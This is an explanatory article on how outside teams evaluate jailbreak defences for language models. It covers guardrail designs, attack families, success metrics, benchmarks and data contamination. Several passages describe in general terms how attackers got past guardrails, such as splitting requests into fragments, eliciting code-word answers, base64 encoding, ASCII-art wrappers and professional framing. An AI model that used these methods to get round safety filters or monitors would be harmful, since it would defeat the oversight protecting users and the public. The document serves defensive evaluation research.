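# Independent evaluation of jailbreak defences with reproduced published attacks

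## What a jailbreak defence is and what testing one involves

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for things like malware or help with chemical weapons. People have got past this training with role-play, encoded text, invented chat histories in which the model has already complied, and strings of characters found by computer search. A jailbreak defence is anything meant to stop such inputs from working, whether it operates inside the model or outside it.

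Developers test their own jailbreak defences, but in an independent evaluation an outside team does the testing. The team gathers jailbreak methods that others have published, builds working versions, runs them against the defended model and counts how often it gives harmful help. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a large example in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and ran them against the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

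### Where a defence can sit

One defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call this a model-level defence and contrast it with system-level defences, which add safety measures around the model without changing it. Most of the added measures relevant here are guardrails, usually classifiers that score text for harmfulness and block it if the score is above a threshold.

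An input filter screens the user's message before the model answers. An output filter screens the answer, often while the model is still producing it. Each can miss attacks because it checks only one side of the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe both weaknesses in tests of Anthropic's earlier guardrails. Attackers got past the input filter by splitting a request into innocent-looking fragments scattered through a longer text. They got past the output filter by having the model answer in code words that mean little without the question. The Anthropic team responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the input that prompted it.

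Other guardrails work on material that the user may never see. A reasoning monitor screens the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer. Timm and colleagues recommend it because this text may show that the model is complying even when the visible answer is encoded or translated. An activation monitor uses the numbers inside the network. Its simplest form is a linear probe, which computes, at each token (a word or piece of a word),

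p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ stands for the model's internal activations at that point, W and b are weights that the developer has fitted on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. One odd token can push p up by accident, and Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over a window of neighbouring tokens when they train the probe.

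Production systems combine these parts in layers. In the final Anthropic design, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute and determines whether to block them. A developer's "defence" is therefore usually several defences, and a result for one layer does not establish how well the whole system works.

### Technique, request and prompt

People use "jailbreak" loosely for a method, a forbidden question or the text that somebody sends, but evaluators need to distinguish the three. An attack technique is the general method, such as wrapping a request in fiction or translating it into a rare language. A harmful request is the forbidden thing the attacker wants, before any technique is applied. An attack prompt applies one technique to one harmful request, and it is what the evaluator runs and scores. In the literature, Mazeika and colleagues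 call harmful requests "behaviors" and attack prompts "test cases". Timm and colleagues call the requests "attacker goals" and use "variants" for combinations of techniques with every detail fixed.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task in one line: find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here G is the harmful request and P is the attack prompt. The judge, which may be a person, a model or a rule, compares the response with G, not P. A dangerous response can therefore count as a failed attack. For example, the human labellers at FAR.AI marked an attempt as failed if the model gave working instructions for a harmful task other than the one requested.

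A hypothetical test shows why it matters to separate techniques from requests. Suppose ten techniques are each applied to twenty requests, making 200 attack prompts, and 20 of the prompts succeed. The success rate is 10% whether one technique worked on all twenty requests or all ten techniques worked on the same two requests. In the first case, anyone who learns the working technique can ask for whatever they like. In the second, the two requests may be so mild that the model would have answered them without any technique.

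A universal jailbreak is a technique, or a fixed combination of techniques, that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Studies set different thresholds for success. Cunningham and colleagues adopt an existing definition that requires success on a majority of the target questions, while Timm and colleagues require it on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

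A fixed attack, however sophisticated, is one that the evaluator prepares without looking at how the tested system responds. An adaptive attack changes based on those responses. Timm and colleagues call the two types "static" and "dynamic". They count an attack as static even if a language model rewrites the request, as long as it does so once and without access to the target's answer. A scripted second message is also static if it is sent regardless of the first answer. A program that queries the target, checks the outcome and tries again is dynamic. By the same reasoning, a prompt that somebody spent weeks optimising against one model becomes a fixed attack when an evaluator replays it against another.

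Fixed attacks need far fewer resources than a search against the live target. Such a search is practical for a handful of prompts but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests, so FAR.AI's first leaderboard uses only fixed attacks. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. A high success rate for fixed attacks is therefore enough to show that a defence is weak, but a persistent attacker might still succeed where that rate is low.

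### The basic measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that draw harmful help from the defended system. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a request y, an attack method g and a target model f as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

The method g produces N attack prompts x₁ to x_N. The model answers each with a text of T tokens, and the judge c returns 1 if the answer fulfils y and 0 if it does not. Under the word-matching judges of earlier papers, the choice of T alone could change the ASR by up to 30%, and those papers did not all use the same value. Mazeika and colleagues fixed T at 512.

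The basic measures of a guardrail are its detection rate (the share of harmful inputs it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags). For a judge, the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks it scores as successes. The table gives invented counts for one guardrail in front of one model, at two thresholds.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
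| Attack prompts run | 200 | 200 |
| Guardrail flags the prompt | 150 | 170 |
| Prompt passes, model gives no harmful help | 30 | 18 |
| Prompt passes, model gives harmful help | 20 | 12 |
| Harmless prompts run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guardrail flags the harmless prompt | 10 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 6% |

Each column shows an operating point, which is a threshold together with its detection rate and false-positive rate. The strict setting catches 20 more attack prompts but also blocks 30 more harmless ones. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a guardrail that flags every prompt detects 100% of attacks.

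Deployed guardrails use thresholds that block far fewer harmless messages than those in either column. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless messages a day would block 10,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their first comparison so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When they ran their final system silently on Anthropic's live traffic, it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Testing a guardrail at a different threshold from the one used in deployment does not measure how it performs in practice.

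### Testing the guardrail and testing the system

In the lenient column, the guardrail missed 50 attack prompts, but only 20 of them led to harmful help because the model refused the other 30 or answered them uselessly. The attack success rate would therefore be a quarter if the test checked only whether the guardrail flagged the input, and a tenth if it checked whether the whole system produced harmful help.

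You can't calculate one figure from the other, because the result depends on which attacks the guardrail misses. Suppose a second guardrail catches only 120 of the 200 prompts, but most of the 80 it misses are clumsy attacks that the model refuses anyway. If 5 succeed, the ASR is 2.5%. Judged alone, this guardrail is worse than the first, but it protects this model better.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) separates the two measurements for AI systems that act in a physical environment. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never steps in, and its hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome happens. The hazard success rate is typically lower, because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction that reaches it. The benchmark also tests each guardrail with the same agent, so that differences in the results come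 from the guardrails. In their first comparison, Cunningham and colleagues changed the model as well as the guardrail, with the old guardrail protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one protecting Claude Opus 4. They argue from earlier Anthropic work that the classifier matters far more than the model behind it, which may well be right, but this comparison can't rule out that the change of model affected the results.

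An input that a defence misses may also cause less than full harm because some attack techniques make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, first plainly and then through two fragmenting attacks. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Timm and colleagues warn against relying on this loss as protection, citing newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

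Guardrail-only tests remain useful because they need few resources, produce no harmful text, and show a developer which layer failed. However, outsiders often cannot run them on a commercial model, because the company's interface may return the same refusal whether a filter or the model stopped the request. In that case, outsiders can measure only the behaviour of the whole system.

### The steps of an evaluation

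An independent evaluator first chooses which attacks to test. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) groups similar known attacks, tries the attacks in each group with the same query limit, and keeps the effective ones as representatives. The evaluator then rebuilds the chosen attacks as working code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that does this from the text of the original papers, with success rates that differ from the published ones by 0.26 percentage points on average. The fidelity gap is the reproduced attack's success rate minus the published rate under matched settings.

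Next, the evaluator applies the techniques to harmful requests. Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains, including biological threats and cyberattacks. Applying 1,500 combinations of techniques to every request would produce 540,000 attack prompts for each model.

Testers also add harmless requests at this stage as controls. Chao and colleagues pair each of their 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. For example, they pair a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have illegally exploited charitable donations. A defence that blocks both is reacting to the topic. It also helps to send the harmful requests without any jailbreak technique, because otherwise testers can't tell whether the technique caused a success.

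The evaluator then runs the test under settings fixed in advance and written down. Timm and colleagues avoided most of the 540,000 prompts by running in stages. They first tested each combination on 8 requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full 72. A judge scores every response, and the choice of judge matters because, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes, different judges use different definitions of success.

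The evaluator can summarise the scores as an ASR for each technique, domain or model, or as a count of universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's headline result is a count. Of 1,000 randomly assembled combinations, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last step is to write the report. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that it include the judge's version and instructions, the requests and the rule for selecting them, and how much the results vary when the evaluator repeats the complete run. Some details have to be withheld from the public. FAR.AI redacted the successful attacks from its public version and gave the companies the full text beforehand.

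### Shared test collections

Researchers testing the first attacks on chatbots mostly made up their own test material. AdvBench, which appeared in 2023, gave them a shared set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, which later grew to 574 and 520, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticises AdvBench for including requests that no text model could fulfil, such as producing a music video, and several dozen entries that all amount to building a bomb. Testing methods also still differed, and Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct set-ups in earlier papers. Their HarmBench, released in February 2024, offered 510 requests and a single procedure, which they applied to 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench followed the same year with 100 requests, 55% of them new, and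 a public archive of attack prompts. Publication also makes such collections less useful over time. Attackers move on to methods that a static set does not contain, and Timm and colleagues expect verbatim public prompts to become less effective because companies patch the widely circulated ones. Public test items can also end up in new models' training data, which shortens the time for which a test is reliable, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues for benchmarks in general. Guardrails can also fail on new attacks, and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a comparison of 18 defences, attributes some of these failures to the narrow range of jailbreaks used to build them.

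## How a defence comes to fit its developer's own data

The classifier in a guardrail learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, including differences that have nothing to do with harm. It overfits when it relies on peculiarities of that data and so does worse on other data. Developers can overfit a defence unintentionally. The same company usually supplies the training examples, the user traffic used to set the threshold, and the attacks used to test the result. If all of this material shares a peculiarity, the company's own tests will not reveal the overfitting.

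### Training examples from one source

If a company's chatbot serves mostly programmers, the harmless examples used to train its guardrail will contain a lot of code and few questions from nurses, so the guardrail may treat an ordinary question about drug doses as suspicious. The attacks in the training data are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones people happened to try on this company's product.

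Developers can widen the range of their training data with synthetic examples written by language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for the first version of its guardrails. The team wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content is harmful and which is permissible, and used it to generate training data. When a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate more. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in its automated tests. The later versions by Cunningham and colleagues also learn from synthetic data, and their paper lists training data "more representative of production traffic" as a possible improvement.

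Synthetic text carries the habits of phrasing and structure of the language model that wrote it, and other software can recognise them. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) encountered this while building the guardrail benchmark in *BELLS-O*. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and outperformed every other system by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of the test prompts. After a model from outside the tested group paraphrased those 380, the Mistral classifier's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. The drop amounts to about 33 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, all presumably among the 380. The team did not use an independent method to check whether the classifier was recognising Mistral's style, but it is hard to see why else paraphrasing would have lowered only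 that classifier's score.

The same thing could happen in training if one model writes all the harmful examples and real users write the harmless ones, because whether the model wrote an example then predicts its label almost perfectly. A guardrail that learned to recognise the model's writing would do very well on more examples from that model but could miss an attack written by a person.

### A threshold set on the developer's traffic

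To choose a threshold, a developer usually scores a large sample of harmless messages and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share score above it. The developer then runs attacks it held out of training and reports how many score above the threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer lets its defence flag 0.1% of harmless traffic, and the defence catches 95% of the developer's held-out attacks. An outside evaluator then brings harmless text from another source, perhaps questions from chemistry students, and attacks built from published techniques. The defence's scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are 0 for the developer's harmless traffic, 4.74 for its own attacks, 0.83 for the outside harmless text and 3.40 for the outside attacks. The developer's threshold for flagging is then 3.09.

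| Material | Share flagged at the developer's threshold (3.09) | Share flagged at a raised threshold (3.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's harmless traffic | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| Developer's held-out attacks | 95% | 79% |
| Outside harmless text | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Outside attacks | 62% | 30% |

The outside harmless text scores less than one standard deviation higher than the developer's traffic, yet it sets off twelve times as many false alarms. The threshold sits far out in the tail of the score distribution, where a small shift changes the flagged share many times over. If the evaluator raises the threshold until the outside text also produces 0.1% false alarms, the guardrail catches only 30% of the outside attacks, compared with 95% at the same false-alarm rate on the developer's own data.

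Real results also depend on the choice of harmless text, though the differences are smaller. In their first comparison, Cunningham and colleagues tuned both guardrails to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic the older one refused 0.073%, almost twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%. At the same WildChat setting, the team's linear probe flagged more benign scientific requests than its separate classifiers did.

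### Red-team findings on both sides of the test

Developers pay or invite people to attack their systems before real attackers do. This practice, called red-teaming, produces some of the most realistic attacks a company has, so the company wants to use them for both training and testing.

If an attack prompt appears in both the training and the test data, the classifier may have memorised it. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because a red-teamer who finds a promising idea will submit it dozens of times with small changes, and a random split would put some versions in the training set and others in the test set. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the data by person, so their test set of about 7,000 exchanges came only from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifier.

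This is a good safeguard, but people in one programme still work on the same kind of target questions under the same rules and rewards, and may settle on similar methods. Results for Anthropic's two-stage system, from the same paper, hint that this can leave weaknesses unfound. Participants in the company's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries and found no single jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions about as fully as an unprotected model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

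A test set can also influence a defence that never trains on it. Each time a developer tries several designs and keeps the one with the best test result, it fits the design to that test set a little. The Anthropic team combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores,

z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

and chose α for each pair so as to minimise the attack success rate on the test set. The reported success rates for these combinations are therefore the best that any weighting could achieve on those exchanges, and somewhat optimistic for new ones. The effect is probably small for the main combination, since equal weights did almost as well. New attacks on a finished system avoid the problem, and the team gathered those too: red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

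### Public prompts in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data of the system under test. This can happen by accident, when a developer collects text from the web, or deliberately, when a developer trains a guardrail on a public list of jailbreaks, which is an obvious source of training data. Training on the list is a sensible defence, but the guardrail's score on that list is then weak evidence of how well it stops other attacks.

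*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, with 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. Young suggests that the guardrails may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them, and recommends judging guardrails by how well they generalise.

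The public and new sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which affects the scores because the percentages count correct verdicts on both kinds together. The study's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, but its error counts by category imply that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it had never seen any of the prompts.

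Young's published totals are enough to remove this effect. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public ones and somewhere between 29% and 36% of the new ones, depending on how it did on the ten harmless prompts, so the different mix explains almost none of its drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap is a weak reason to prefer it, because it caught only roughly half of the harmful prompts in each set. Young also reports that this model let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, which is consistent with 49.9% correct verdicts only if more than a third of its replies contained no usable verdict. In about a tenth of cases, it started answering the prompt instead of classifying it.

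The possibility that the new prompts were simply more difficult is harder to rule out. Of the 145 prompts, 47 present a request as research and 28 as corporate business. Most of the other categories have ten prompts each, among them social engineering, requests at the edge of policy and mental-health crises. Young wrote the prompts for this study and acknowledges that they may lean towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. One sample prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. In another, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the first of these prompts, on its own, contains little that would justify blocking it, and many people would say that a guardrail shouldn't.

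Other results in the study also count against memorised benchmarks as a simple explanation. Jailbreaks collected from the web in 2022 and 2023 had been public for years, yet the ten guardrails together misjudged 56.9% of them. On the plain requests from JailbreakBench, the error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8%, depending on the category. Public availability evidently doesn't guarantee detection, and the type of prompt greatly affects the error rate.

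Waibl and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3Guard, on 1,100 plain harmful requests, and it caught 94.9% of them. They report that about 420 of the requests came from existing datasets and the other 680 or so were handwritten or synthetic. Even if every miss was among these new prompts, the model caught about 92% of them. The team used a strict mode that counts "controversial" verdicts as harmful, so the settings may differ from Young's. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Qwen3Guard fails on new prompts merely because they are new. It seems to fail when a prompt presents a harmful request as serving a respectable purpose.

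Young acknowledges that contamination is unproven and that a shift in the type of prompt could produce the same gap. A fairer test would compare public prompts with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. The new set included ten direct requests for dangerous help and ten blunt attempts to override instructions, but the study's table of errors by category omits both groups. The study still supports a narrower finding that is useful to a buyer, which is that the guardrail's score of 91% on public collections did not predict how it would handle professionally framed requests.

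### Leaving out one source at a time

A developer that controls the training can measure its dependence on particular sources directly. The method is called leave-one-dataset-out testing, and it works as follows:

1. Collect K datasets from different sources.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train the classifier on the other K − 1.
4. Test it on the dataset that was set aside and record the result.
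5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each dataset has been left out once.
6. Average the K results, or pool all the predictions and calculate one overall figure.

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into, say, five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Prompts from every source then appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can score higher by recognising where a prompt came from.

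Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two procedures on 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. These included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract hidden information and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or other material an AI system reads. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. One very small dataset was merged into a similar one, leaving 17 datasets, each held out in turn.

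The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest to its lowest value. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = (1 / (n₊ · n₋)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(xᵢ⁺) > s(xⱼ⁻)]

Here s is the classifier's score, x⁺ and x⁻ are malicious and harmless prompts, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of each. The bracket equals 1 when the malicious prompt scores higher, 0.5 when the two tie, and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

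The classifier's AUC was 0.996 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing, which is 8.4 points lower. It therefore misranked 4 in 1,000 pairs of positive and negative examples under the first procedure and 88 in 1,000 under the second. On three other models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. Fomin pooled their predictions because eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, and AUC requires both. If one classifier gives consistently higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy on a single dataset avoids this problem. For six datasets with official test portions, Fomin compared the classifier's accuracy after training on other prompts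 from the same dataset with its accuracy after training on none of that dataset's prompts.

| Dataset | Content | Same source in training | Source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
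| enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Attempts to override instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, so small gaps between them mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. The Enron row is the most relevant to a developer's traffic because the emails are harmless. A classifier trained on some of them falsely flagged 0.8% of the rest, while one trained without any of them falsely flagged 17.4%. At the same threshold, a classifier trained without Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on it.

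Fomin then looked for shortcuts that might explain this. A second classifier, trained on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, was right 89.1% of the time. It reached 96.6% when a sparse autoencoder had broken the activations down into many separate features. Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's source usually determines its label.

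To find features that depend on a particular source, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight when dataset i was missing, w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾:

r = minᵢ ( w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w )

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its importance whichever dataset is left out, while a value near or below 0 means that its usefulness came from one dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) had a value below 0.5, and one of them kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav prompts. Other reasonable cut-offs put the share between 14% and 56%.

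This shows that shortcuts exist, but not that they cause the whole gap. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin makes no causal claim. Erasing the directions in the activations that best identify a dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, so information about the source and information about harm seem to overlap. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Restricting the comparison to five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt still left a gap of 12.5 points in accuracy, so one-sided datasets cannot be the only reason.

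An outsider cannot repeat this procedure on a commercial guardrail, because it requires retraining the classifier without one of its training data sources. The closest substitute is to test the guardrail on material the developer did not have.

### Guardrails that react to the form of an attack

BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, is an outside test of this kind. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used it to compare five specialised guardrails with general language models instructed to label each prompt harmful or benign. The benchmark separates the content of a request from the way it is presented. It has 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions modified with jailbreak techniques.

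GPT-4 flagged 86.8% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form and 86.6% of the plain ones, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless plain prompts. LLM Guard, an open-source product, flagged 79.9% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the plain harmful requests. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 54.5% and 4.9% respectively. (The headings of the jailbreak and plain columns appear to be swapped in the paper's summary table, since the figures match the results by harm category only when the headings are reversed.) LLM Guard also missed every harmful request that the testers had encoded in base64, a standard way of representing data as text. An accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some guardrails flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

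Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that these products recognise the surface of familiar jailbreaks and do not understand the request. The figures fit that reading, with some reservations. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect jailbreaks, so it is a little unfair to fault them for passing a plain question. The team replies that a real misuse filter has to handle both. GPT-4 also produced the first round of harm labels, which may have helped its own score. And the overall BELLS score combines the measures as

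¼ · (detection of jailbreaks) + ¼ · (detection of plain requests) + ½ · (1 − false-positive rate)

so a guardrail that never flags anything gets 0.5. The false-positive rate in this formula covers only plain harmless prompts, which means that a guardrail loses nothing for blocking the hot chocolate recipe.

The advantage of general models has since become less clear-cut. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers in 2026, and on plain requests the best specialised guardrails matched the best general models and usually answered faster. The old pattern persisted for jailbreaks. On harmless requests in jailbreak form, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised guardrails and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in the same wrappers. Blocking all such wrappers may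 be sensible for some products whose ordinary users have no reason to send them, but a guardrail that responds to the wrapper offers little protection once attackers find one it doesn't recognise. One such wrapper was text drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters, and 17 of the 19 systems tested on it detected less than half of the attacks.

### Sources and mechanisms before numbers

An external test set can have the same weakness as the developer's own. Ten thousand rewordings of one role-play jailbreak mostly measure how a guardrail handles that role-play. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little the extra prompts add. If n prompts come in equal groups of m from the same source, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in a group, the set is worth about

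n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent prompts. With ten sources of 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.3, a thousand prompts are worth about 33. Doubling the number of prompts from each source leaves the figure at 33. Doubling the number of sources raises it to 65.

One of the jailbreak sets in the BELLS-O comparison, for example, applies 843 combinations of techniques to eleven requests, yielding 9,069 prompts. Only one of the eleven requests is harmless, so every false alarm on this set comes from that same request, altered by different techniques. Waibl and colleagues note that Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's detector, has an average false-positive rate above 25% only because of this set.

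Datasets with different names can also be so similar that training on one partly prepares a defence for the other, as with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, the probe still recognised 71.1% of the prompts in these two collections. Leaving out both together reduced this to 44.6%. An evaluator therefore needs attacks that work by different mechanisms, such as encoding, fictional framing and distraction, as well as material that different people gathered in different ways. The source matters even within one kind of attack. When left out one at a time, AdvBench had 90.8% of its prompts recognised and HarmBench 42.8%.

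The developer's own traffic remains the best evidence of false alarms in a particular product, because the rate users experience depends on what they write and in what proportions. Measuring very low rates also takes many prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B raised no false alarms on the 300 harmless plain prompts in BELLS-O, but the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Confirming a rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single alarm. A company can run that check on live traffic within hours. Its flag rate is a cautious estimate of the share of messages it wrongly blocks, since some of the flagged messages are real attacks.

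The traffic figure holds for that product and that group of users, and it may change when the company sells the same model to a hospital or a chemistry department. It is also weak evidence of how well the guardrail detects attacks, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic and the ones it misses are not flagged or counted.

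## Choosing published attacks that represent the field

Researchers have published far more jailbreaks than anyone could rebuild and test, so every evaluator has to choose a sample. Evaluators often call their samples representative, but the word can mean at least four things.

### What a sample can represent

A sample of attacks can represent the research literature, the mechanisms by which jailbreaks work, the attempts real people make, or the attacks that still succeed. Which of these it represents matters even when the pool of attacks is small. The figures below are invented. The last two columns give each attack's success rate on a current model, first without the defence under test and then with it.

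| Attack | Mechanism | Papers testing it | Share of real attempts | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Role-play | 40 | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| B | Role-play | 30 | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| C | Role-play | 5 | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| D | Optimised text | 60 | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| E | Optimised text | 35 | 0% | 15% | 2% |
| F | Encoding | 20 | 8% | 30% | 10% |
| G | Encoding | 4 | 2% | 60% | 30% |
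| H | Multi-turn persuasion | 6 | 5% | 70% | 50% |

Suppose the evaluator can run only four attacks. The four that appear in the most papers (A, B, D and E) have an average success rate of 1.5% against the defence. Choosing the best-known attack for each mechanism gives A, D, F and H, which average 15.8%. The four most common in real use (A, B, C and F) average 6%, and the four that work best without the defence (C, F, G and H) average 25.5%.

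The right sample of attacks depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that wants to predict how many of next week's jailbreak attempts will succeed needs a sample based on real use. A regulator worried about a determined attacker should test with attacks that still work, because that attacker will drop methods that fail. When nobody knows which attacks will come next, a sample that covers a range of mechanisms is useful because it shows which kinds of attack the defence misses. Sampling by number of papers makes the results easy to compare with earlier research, but I can think of no threat that such a sample represents.

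Data on which attacks people actually use is the hardest to get. A developer can see jailbreak attempts on its own product, while outsiders mostly see what people post online. People who plan serious harm have little reason to post their methods.

### Five families and their uneven results

*SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), divides jailbreaks into five families. People write manual jailbreaks themselves. In optimisation-based attacks, an algorithm changes the prompt step by step to make compliance more likely. In generation-based attacks, another language model writes the prompt. Implicit attacks hide the request, for example by translating it or splitting it up. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation.

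The team chose nine attacks to represent these families and ran them against 13 guardrail configurations in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each attack, the table shows the number of prompts or harmful requests, the success rate without any guardrail, and the share of attacks that got past Meta's Prompt Guard and WildGuard, an open moderation model, when these guardrails screened the input.

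| Family | Attack | Number | Success without guardrail | Prompt Guard lets through | WildGuard lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Prompts found online | 1,000 | 7.8% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Optimisation | GCG | 100 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Optimisation | AutoDAN | 100 | 2% | 42% | 2% |
| Generation | TAP | 100 | 13% | 94% | 6% |
| Generation | LLM-Fuzzer | 100 | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit | DrAttack | 100 | 10% | 94% | 50% |
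| Implicit | MultiJail (Bengali) | 315 | 4.4% | 100% | 79.7% |
| Multi-turn | ActorAttack | 600 | 22.7% | 99.5% | 75.7% |
| Multi-turn | X-Teaming | 100 | 91% | 100% | 98% |

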